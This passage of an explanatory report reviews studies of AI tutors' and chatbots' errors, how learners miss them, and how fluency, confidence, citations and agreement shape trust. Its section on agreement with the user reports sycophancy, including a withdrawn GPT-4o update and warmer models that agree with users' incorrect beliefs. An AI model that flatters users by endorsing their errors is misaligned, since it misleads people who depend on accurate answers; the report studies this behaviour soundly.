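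Students can report only the errors they noticed, so a survey like this leans towards errors that are easy to spot, such as code that fails when run or an invented article that a search can't find. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, avoided this problem by reading all the feedback themselves. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam of 38 questions, and GPT-4 commented on their answers. Although the model received the lecturer's correct solutions along with each answer, 167 of its 2,389 comments (7%) contained an error, an average of between two and three faulty comments per student. However, the researchers defined errors broadly to include anything likely to confuse a beginner.

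Most of the errors went to students who had answered incorrectly and so had the greatest need for an explanation. The published counts imply that about 11% of the comments on wrong answers were faulty, roughly four times the 2.6% rate for comments on right answers.

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by whether a student would notice them. Some were plainly odd: GPT-4 rejected "0.3021 euros" because the model solution was "30 cents", and it brought birds and fish into a question about cat and dog owners. A confident student would ignore these, but an unsure one might waste time on them or start to doubt a correct answer. The researchers worry more about convincing explanations that are wrong. In eight comments, GPT-4 confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. In another 30, it treated a variable that recorded only whether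 a household had children as the number of children. A student who first learned about regression a few weeks earlier would have little chance of catching that. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the comments as rather or very useful.

A tutor can also mislead a student by failing to point out a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research showing that feedback is particularly harmful when it calls a wrong answer right, because students find this kind of error harder to detect. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children built programs in Scratch, a language of coloured blocks, while Gemini watched their screens and talked to them. Researchers classified 1,170 of Gemini's turns in classrooms. There was a real error to notice in 555 of them, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two thirds. One uncorrected error can persist through several turns,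 so the share of distinct errors missed may differ.

Other tests of AI tutors give very different rates. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) found that 90% of maths tutoring dialogues gave good instructional support but only 56.6% were entirely correct. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms where supervising tutors found factual errors in only five of 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Part of the gap arises because the first study graded whole dialogues, which a single error was enough to fail, as under Saturn's all-or-nothing rule, while the second counted individual messages. LearnLM, a newer model, still did far better than GPT-4 did in Munich.

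### Planted errors in a statistics course

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured harm. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics, placed it in a learning environment like those of online course platforms, and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic being studied. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, were free to use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines while working through practice problems. They could report a problem with any reply by clicking a button below it, and the researchers paid a small bonus for doing so.

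According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though they had better conditions for catching one than most students ever have. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right on average, while those who encountered none got 60% to 66%. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

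Many participants checked a reply only if it clashed with something they already knew. This sensibly saves an expert time, but a beginner may not know anything that contradicts a wrong answer. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially on a new topic, and its fluent, confident style encouraged that assumption. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors correctly more often.

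Non-native speakers of English and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. When errors occurred, scores fell furthest among learners with less prior knowledge of statistics and among women. The reason women lost more marks is unclear.

A loss of 30 to 40 points is probably near the most that one wrong answer can do. The study was quasi-experimental, which generally means that researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. The planted errors also concerned the topics the learners were practising, whereas many hallucinations in an ordinary course would concern things that no exercise tests. The scores come from practice problems, too, and a learner who copies a wrong formula will get the problem wrong whether or not they remember it. The 15% figure is harder to discount,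 because the bonus, the textbook and the button should all have raised it.

A textbook error is more likely to be reported than an error in a private chat because many students read the same text. If 30 students read the error and each independently has a 15% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.85³⁰, or less than 1%. Students would tend to miss the same errors, so the actual chance of no report would be higher, but a teacher would still often hear about the error. Each student who asks a chatbot may get a different reply, so one student's report does little to help the others.

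### Wrong feedback that still taught something

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented a much more reassuring result at the same July 2025 conference. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, they randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups on an online maths platform. Three groups received feedback from a language model on twelve problems. The feedback was always correct for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. The team measured learning by the gain in score on identical questions asked before and after each lesson.

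Correct feedback produced larger gains than no feedback, and so did feedback that was always wrong. The group whose feedback was right half the time did not improve significantly.

Steinbach and colleagues think that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and worked harder as a result. These learners spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than those without feedback, and learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. Working out why an explanation fails is a good way to learn the material. This account fits the data, but the trial did not test it directly. The extended abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found wrong feedback useful. According to one sentence, the always-wrong group rated the feedback as more useful than the other two groups did, but according to a later one, usefulness ratings declined as errors increased.

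The weak result for the half-wrong group also fits, because learners have less reason to distrust any particular message when half of them are right. But with about 63 people in each group, a real gain could easily have failed to reach significance. The always-wrong group is the least like real life. The Munich error rate of 7% falls between the rates for the always-correct and half-wrong groups, a range this trial did not cover.

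Another explanation is that wrong feedback can contain much correct teaching. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, showed learners explanations with arithmetic errors and incorrect final answers. These learners gained less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answer. An explanation can still show how to set up an equation correctly, even if the multiplication that follows is wrong. The Munich comments on ordinal variables contained no comparable teaching, because the error was in the idea the student needed to learn.

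### Students as judges

Students do much better when a researcher asks them outright whether an answer is correct. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong. Students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments, or 92%. They also rejected correct solutions 21% of the time. (One passage of the paper claims that they were worse with the wrong solutions, but its own counts show the opposite.)

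The task was far easier than the one behind Li's 15%, although the result looks like the reverse. The students knew they were there to judge solutions, so they didn't have to notice the error while trying to learn something else. They had also studied at least one of the two subjects, and each question came with a short list of possible answers. Four questions at one university are too few to support a general detection rate.

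The wrongful rejections matter more than they seem to. Suppose a student with these detection rates judges 1,000 answers from a tool that is wrong 7% of the time, as GPT-4 was in Munich. She would reject 64 of the 70 wrong answers and 196 of the 930 right ones. About three quarters of her rejections would be false alarms, and she would spend time looking each one up. After enough false alarms, it would be natural for her to stop checking.

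Students who used AI more frequently tended to do worse on this test, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between frequency of use and correct judgments. Heavy use may weaken students' judgment, or students who understand less physics may use AI more. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

Students often check an answer by going back to the same model, but this may not expose an error. About half of the useful comments that Shoufan and Esmaeil collected on spotting hallucinations described some form of verification. In 30% of those, the student used the same model, for instance to ask the question again and see whether the answer changed. Deutsch and Oca put 20 mechanics questions to GPT-5.1 a hundred times each. On two of them, it chose the same wrong answer every time, so asking again would have made a student more confident in the error.

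Students catch some errors in ordinary use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a real chat in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student, who already had the right number, asked whether it wasn't 12.167. After that one message, ChatGPT apologised and corrected itself, and the student went on to the next question.

### Answering with the AI's advice in view

Medical students are useful for studying the effects of wrong answers because their exam cases have known answers and their training is fairly uniform. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novices to work with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the test used 25 multiple-choice cases from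 the American medical licensing exam. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, and the students who saw them also had confidence that poorly matched their accuracy. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the researchers had verified them.

The harm is credible, but the lack of benefit is less certain, because a moderate gain could go undetected in groups of about 37 and another trial found a benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who worked with a language model diagnosed more accurately than both students without it and the model alone. Those students used the model in real time, which may help more than reading a finished explanation.

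Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the university's biomedical informatics department, reports a study that measured both sides. When the AI was right, its explanations improved the diagnostic accuracy of members of the public by about 13%. When it was wrong, they reduced it by about 21%. If we treat the two figures as comparable, an AI that is right with probability p helps on average when

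13p > 21(1 − p)

which gives p > 21/34, or about 62%. For Teng's students the gain from correct explanations was close to zero, so almost any error rate would leave them worse off on average. The accuracy of practising doctors held steady in the Columbia study even when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale.

Training does not immediately protect learners from wrong answers. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied medical students who had not yet started work on the wards. AI helped them most when their own diagnoses were weakest, but they did not appear to distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one.

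Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, ran a similar test on master's students in two computing courses. Some students saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations during a multiple-choice test, including the wrong ones, and others did not. These are the average scores at the first attempt, with the two groups that worked alone combined:

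| Course | Students working alone | Students shown GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data analysis | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Computer vision | 93% | 86% | 84% |

In both courses, the students who saw the answers scored closer to GPT-4o's own score, which was an advantage where the model was more accurate than they were and a disadvantage where it was less accurate. The pattern is only suggestive, because nine or ten students in each course saw the answers at the first attempt and the main statistical tests found no significant effect. Still, it would be expected if students adopt much of what they see without separating the good from the bad.

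### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Teng and Stamatakis recorded answers that students gave with the AI's text available, so a student who followed bad advice lost the mark. Li's practice scores came from a session in which learners could consult the chatbot at any time. Steinbach and Kumar measured how much learners had gained from the feedback or explanations and found the mildest effects. A learner can follow a wrong explanation at the time and still learn something from the exercise, so the same person could show a loss on answers given with the AI available and a gain on a measure of learning.

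How obvious the error is probably matters most. Learners in Steinbach's always-wrong group had twelve chances to notice that something was wrong, while Li's participants used a chatbot that, like commercial products, could be right for long stretches. A tool that is rarely wrong could therefore do more harm per error than one that is often wrong, because its users have less reason to check its answers. Its total harm would still usually be lower. Cutting the error rate from 7% to 0.1% removes 69 of every 70 errors, so each remaining error would have to do 70 times the damage to cancel the improvement.

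Prior knowledge helps learners spot errors. It protected doctors in the Columbia study and reduced the fall in scores in Li's. In Steinbach's trial, learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate, but their gains did not differ significantly from those of others. Prior knowledge also reduces the benefit of a correct explanation. The computer vision students already averaged 93% on their own, so GPT-4o's explanations could improve their scores only slightly but could still mislead them in several ways.

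Whether a learner overcomes the error also depends on whether they later see the right answer. A student who goes over the mock exam with a lecturer the following week may discover that a comment was wrong and remember the correction well. Someone studying alone for a professional qualification may carry the error into the exam. There is little direct evidence on this. A simple experiment would give two groups the same wrong explanations, show one group the correct solution a day later, and test both after a month.

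### False content and borrowed work

A student who uses a chatbot can learn less even when its answers are correct. If it solves an equation for her, she doesn't get the practice of solving it herself. This harm is separate from the harm hallucinations cause, although reports about AI in schools often treat the two as the same problem.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with high school students in Turkey, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. One group practised maths with unrestricted access to GPT-4, another with a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third with only its textbook and notes. Students with unrestricted access did well on the practice problems but did worse than the textbook group once they lost the tool. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that the hint version removed this loss, but its users learned no more than students with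 a textbook. According to the same paper, a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools had a similar outcome.

*Turning Errors into Successes* attributes the loss to students asking for answers and skipping the struggle that learning requires. The loss disappeared with the version that gave hints instead of answers, which supports this explanation. But the hint version also had teachers' instructions on how to explain each problem, which may have prevented some errors, so false content could have caused part of the loss with the unrestricted version.

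The two harms are fairly easy to tell apart in principle. A student who relies on a tool's false answers should later make the same specific mistakes, such as reading every yes-or-no variable as a count. If she has merely skipped the work, she should be weak across the whole topic, regardless of which answers the tool got right. Researchers who recorded the tool's errors could look for both patterns in the final exam.

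A more accurate model would reduce the first harm but not the second. It might even make the second worse, since a student has less reason to think through an answer that is nearly always right. Noticing an error can have the opposite effect, because the student then has to solve the problem herself. Steinbach and colleagues think roughly this happened in their always-wrong group. The loss after the tool is taken away is not limited to Turkey. *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites the OECD's 2026 Digital Education Outlook, which found that students often produce stronger work with AI but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, when they lose access.

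### When explanations help

AI explanations can still help students learn. In the first of Kumar's experiments, people who read a model's explanations learned more than people who saw only the correct answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried the problem first. Correct feedback also worked better than no feedback in Steinbach's trial, and for many students the realistic alternative is no feedback. The Munich course had about 300 students, too many for a lecturer to comment on 38 answers from each.

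The broadest evidence comes from a Stanford review of research on schools by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. The first edition, in March 2026, found 20 studies that could show cause and effect, and the latest has 52. Only five of the studies added since then examined tools for students in American schools, and the reviewers warn against generalising too broadly.

According to the review, students seem more likely to benefit from AI if they use it to understand an unfamiliar topic. Li, by contrast, suggests that students should perhaps wait to use a chatbot until they know the basics of a concept and are preparing for a test. Both positions are reasonable, because beginners have the most to gain from a good explanation but are also the least able to recognise a bad one.

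The choice between them depends on the tool's error rate. On the Columbia figures, explanations stop helping the average member of the public once more than about 38% of them are wrong. The error rate of the Munich feedback was well below that, even for students who had answered incorrectly. Those figures concern diagnosis, not schoolwork, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest a reasonably accurate tool should help most beginners more than it hurts them. Li's caution makes more sense for a tool that often gets the subject wrong, or for a concept the rest of the course depends on. In either case, students can attempt the problem before they read the explanation, which was the order that worked best in Kumar's experiment, so that they at least have their own answer to compare it with.

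## What makes a false answer look true

A beginner who asks a chatbot about regression usually doesn't know enough to judge the answer's content, but can still judge how well it reads, how sure it sounds, whether it cites anything and whether it fits what they already thought. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a novel challenge. Part of the difficulty is that a clear, detailed explanation of a pension rule is some evidence that a human writer knows the rule, but when a language model produces one, it may show only that the training text contained many clear explanations.

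### Fluency

Text that is easy to read tends to feel true, and good prose from a human writer suggests education and care. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested fluent and curt answers, each in true and false versions, on readers who had passed a quiz on the subject. The readers rated a fluent system that gave false answers as highly as a curt one that gave true answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

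The two answers in this comparison differ in both style and truth, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a curt, false answer gets a credibility rating of b, fluency adds f and truth adds t. The fluent false answer then scores b + f and the curt true one scores b + t, so equal ratings mean that f = t. If f and t are both large, readers noticed the errors and marked the answer down, but fluency offset the lower rating. If both are close to zero, readers missed the errors despite having passed the quiz, and fluency had little or no effect. Plainer wording would make false answers less believable only in the first case.

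The first case seems more likely, because style affected readers' ratings in several other experiments. It would also be worrying for people who know less than Radboud's readers did, because they would notice fewer errors, which makes t smaller, and might rate a fluent wrong answer above a curt correct one.

### Conversational manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people trust a chatbot's wrong answers more when it talks more like a person. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. Participants found the highly conversational version more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that some of the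 false claims were absurd, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Liao and Sundar's explanation relies on people's mental shortcuts about machines. In the surveys behind *Machine heuristic* (2024), people described machines as "expert", "efficient" and "fair", but also "rigid". The "negative machine heuristic" is the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. This belief normally gives people a reason to be wary of a machine's advice. A chatty reply makes it less likely to come to mind, so the user loses a reason for doubt without gaining any evidence that the answer is right.

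The effect is better established than this explanation. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the added trust to a different shortcut, the feeling that another person is present. The experiment also used only false answers, so it can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or raises their trust in all answers.

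The researchers also tested a way to verify the answer. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click it if they wished, and the rest had none of these. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked it. Some who chose to click probably doubted the answer already, so the difference in trust between them and the others may overstate the button's effect.

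Users don't always believe more of a chatbot's mistakes when it sounds nicer. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its errors in a difficult quiz. This result and the one on conversational style can both be right, because politeness differs from a conversational style, and resisting errors in a quiz differs from rating one answer's credibility.

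In real products, changing a chatbot's tone can also change the accuracy of its answers. Researchers at Oxford trained models to sound warmer and evaluated more than 400,000 responses, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) reports that the warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. Accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions. The summary does not list debt advice among the tasks, but people who are behind on their rent often write to a chatbot when they are upset.

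### Length and stated confidence

Eloquent answers are usually longer than curt ones, so some of the apparent effect of fluency may come from length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated the two more clearly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, had given to exam and trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

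A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users normally don't see it. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with readers' confidence in the answers. For each, they measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgment 1.00.

| Model | The model's hidden confidence | Readers' confidence |
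|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

So the models contained usable information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. Readers were also overconfident in the models overall on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In ordinary use, high confidence would be misplaced less often.

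In a second experiment, the team varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third version had no explanation, only the answer and the model's confidence level. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

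An explanation probably persuades readers because each added sentence looks like another reason to accept the conclusion. That inference is often fair with a human expert, since someone who is bluffing tends to run out of things to add. But a language model can write a hundred words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

The same experiment tested stated confidence by opening the explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' estimates followed the wording closely, even though the researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to whether the answer was correct. Following the wording would help readers if it matched the model's internal confidence, which is why uncertainty wording is a popular proposed remedy.

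A confident tone can also make users distrust a chatbot. Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot?* describes an experiment in which 24 people rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded confident. But some became sceptical when it seemed too sure of itself, especially if it could not support its claims. One participant "lost trust immediately". Others thought a chatbot that admitted doubt seemed more honest. The experiment had too few participants to show how common each reaction is.

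### Citations

A citation is a different sort of cue because the reader can check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate ChatGPT's answers for trustworthiness. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for that answer, while others got pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

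Readers rated answers with citations higher than answers without them, and the researchers report that this held even when the citations were random. Five citations raised ratings no more than one did. Readers still gave lower ratings to answers with random citations than to answers with relevant ones, so the quality of the citations had some effect.

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine policy questions, with or without reference links. Links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The effect of links was stronger among people with less education.

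The experiments' results probably differ because the bad citations were bad in different ways. In Ding's experiment, a citation appeared only as a number until the participant hovered over it, which displayed the web address. Someone who had asked about the moon might then see the address of a cookery site. Only the minority who looked could have noticed the mismatch, so the lower ratings presumably came from them. In Li and Aral's experiment, an invented reference could look as if it belonged there. If this difference explains the results, the fabricated citations that language models actually produce are harder to catch than random links.

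Participants in Ding's experiment checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw any citations, 83 checked at least once, averaging between two and three answers each. These figures may overstate how often people checked, since merely resting the mouse on a citation number seems to have counted. But the participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake, and someone about to file a tax return might be more careful.

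People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them, as when a customer lets a mechanic work unsupervised. On this view, doubt leads people to check. Checking could also have lowered trust, because a participant who found an irrelevant page had good reason to lower the rating. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more also clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results, so clicking does not always signal doubt.

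Neither experiment separately tested the most difficult case for a user, in which an answer cites a real, respected source that doesn't support it. Copilot did this when it listed Which? as a source but ignored its advice. Users can at least recognise the poor sources that Which? found in finance answers, such as an Instagram reel.

Li and Aral tested another cue unrelated to accuracy. They displayed a randomly chosen percentage beside some answers and presented it as the share of users who had found the answer helpful. Percentages between 65% and 95% increased trust, and percentages between 5% and 35% reduced it.

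### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Oxford researchers found that their warm models were around 40% more likely than the originals to agree with users' incorrect beliefs. A user's persistence can have a similar effect. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes models that swung between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a single conversation.

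In the experiment closest to coursework, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and another that corrected them. The two behaved alike when the student had no misconception. A separate language model with access to the solutions inferred what the student had misunderstood and passed that to the chatbot.

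With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and fixed the programs less well. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference.

The students rated the agreeable chatbot no higher than the one that corrected them, though they did not mark it down for misleading them either. This result therefore does not show that users trust a chatbot because it flatters them, although people often cite such results as if they did. There is some indirect evidence that agreement adds trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case in favour rated the model as more informative and collaborative and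 reported greater trust in AI. However, the participants were uncertain about the theory beforehand, so the model was not confirming a settled belief.

Agreement misleads mainly because it looks like a second opinion. Imagine a user who is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a tool that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They are both right 48% of the time and both wrong 8% of the time. When they agree, the answer is therefore right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86%. Now suppose the tool sometimes gives way when it would otherwise have disagreed:

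| How often the tool gives way | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|
| Never | 86% |
| Half the time | 69% |
| Always | 60% |

A tool that always agrees with users gives them no new information, but it may leave them as confident as if an independent adviser had confirmed their belief. This can happen when a saver asks how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance and the chatbot accepts the incorrect figure.

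### Are users simply fooled by style?

Style changes how much people believe an answer even when the content stays equally false, as in Liao and Sundar's experiment. But users don't all trust AI uncritically. Li and Aral showed two groups identical text, telling one that AI had generated it and the other that it was an ordinary search result. The group told that it came from AI trusted it less.

The content of a false answer matters as well as its style. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues found that AI models could raise average belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, arguments for the conspiracies became much less effective. The models could presumably still write just as fluently, so if the persuasion had come mostly from style, removing the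 false claims should have made much less difference. Participants were apparently persuaded by the false evidence itself, because they had no quick way to tell that it was false.

Many readers who defer to a chatbot are making a reasonable choice, because they lack the knowledge to do better. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers's study, people gave their own answers after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They would have scored slightly better by always accepting the model's answer.

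### When the cues track accuracy

A cue is useful if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the benefit:

odds of being right, given the cue = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

GPT-4 was wrong 7% of the time in its feedback to the Munich students. If a tool with that error rate is fluent in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a fluent answer is still wrong 7% of the time. If another cue appears in 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is 3, and an answer with that cue is wrong 2.4% of the time.

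Fluency should have a ratio close to 1 for a language model, because models write well whether or not they have the facts right. The results on length suggest much the same for long explanations. The ratio for agreement depends on how readily the tool defers to the user. The Oxford experiment suggests that warmth may even be evidence against an answer, though it compared differently trained models rather than friendly and unfriendly answers from the same model.

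Citations can help readers judge whether an answer is correct, but only if they look at the cited pages. In the BBC news audit, tools that found a correct source almost always took the correct answer from it. A link to a page that covers the exact question is therefore good evidence that the answer is correct, but a link alone may be weak evidence.

Most of these experiments didn't use questions about money or coursework. Liao and Sundar used health claims, and Ding's participants asked whatever they liked. Li and Aral included a few economic questions, such as whether higher taxes on the wealthy raise revenue, but nothing about a person's own finances. Steyvers's exam questions and Bo's programming tasks are reasonably close to what students do. A saver would have more at stake than these participants and could often check an answer more easily, for example by looking up the ISA limit on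 the tax authority's website. A student who asks a chatbot what a poem means has no official answer to look up and has to judge the chatbot's argument.

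## Why users act on answers without checking

A user who finds an answer convincing can act on it, check it first, or leave the question open. Most of the experiments on fluency and citations recorded what people thought of an answer, but two sets of experiments from 2026 looked at how people used one. In both, wrong advice from an AI led many people to give wrong answers that they would not have given alone.

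### "I don't know" almost disappears

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked every participant the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably hallucinate them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

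In Study 1a, some participants could send each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later studies used its recorded answers. From Study 2 onwards, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, participants with AI saw its answer without having to ask.

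| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

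Participants who had the AI answered more questions but got fewer of them right, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right by themselves. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, the average rating without money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with the AI.

Study 4's setup is the closest to seeing an AI summary at the top of a search results page. People who would never have asked for the AI's opinion saw it anyway, and they suspended judgment about as rarely as people who could choose whether to ask.

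### What money changed

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In Study 2, they asked the AI for help on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when nothing was at stake. In Study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Participants with money at stake also got more answers right when the AI was available, although its advice was no better than when nothing was at stake.

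Payment had a weaker effect on how often people answered "I don't know". It made no significant difference in Study 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once. In Study 3 they repeated the payment rule before every question, and the rate of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would change this rate less when people had the AI, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies. The AI had a far larger effect on the rate than payment did.

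Under these rules, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In Study 3, people working alone with money at stake got 27% of the questions right and declined to answer 41%, so they got about 32% wrong. Their average loss over six questions was about 3 cents. People with the AI got 16% right and about 76% wrong, for an average loss of about 36 cents.

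Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. In Study 2, those with both the AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If we read that as a 73.5% chance of being right, answering was worth nearly 5 cents a question. Their choice to answer was consistent with their mistaken belief that they were probably right. The experiments can't show where that belief came from, and the researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer when one was available, or took its fluency as a reason to stop thinking.

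### How far the result reaches

All five experiments used the same six film questions and one weak model. The researchers also tried three leading chatbots, which were often right on five of the questions and failed only on the hardest. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right, though this would do less harm in that case.

The scoring may also exaggerate the fall in accuracy. The hardest question asked which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The right answer was a 2008 Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "a car". Someone working alone could therefore earn the point with a vague guess, while someone who copied the AI's wrong answer, "Fiat 500", could not. The researchers also counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer rather than as suspended judgment, so their measure leaves out doubts that people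 expressed in other ways.

Ten cents is also a very small stake. Without money at stake, a wrong answer was no worse than a blank, so copying the AI's guess was reasonable. The groups with money at stake therefore matter more, and in those groups the AI still removed most of the "I don't know" responses. People would presumably be more careful with a pension decision than with ten cents, but these studies can't show how much more.

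### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over a particular task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the underlying theory as adding a third mode of thought to intuition and deliberation.

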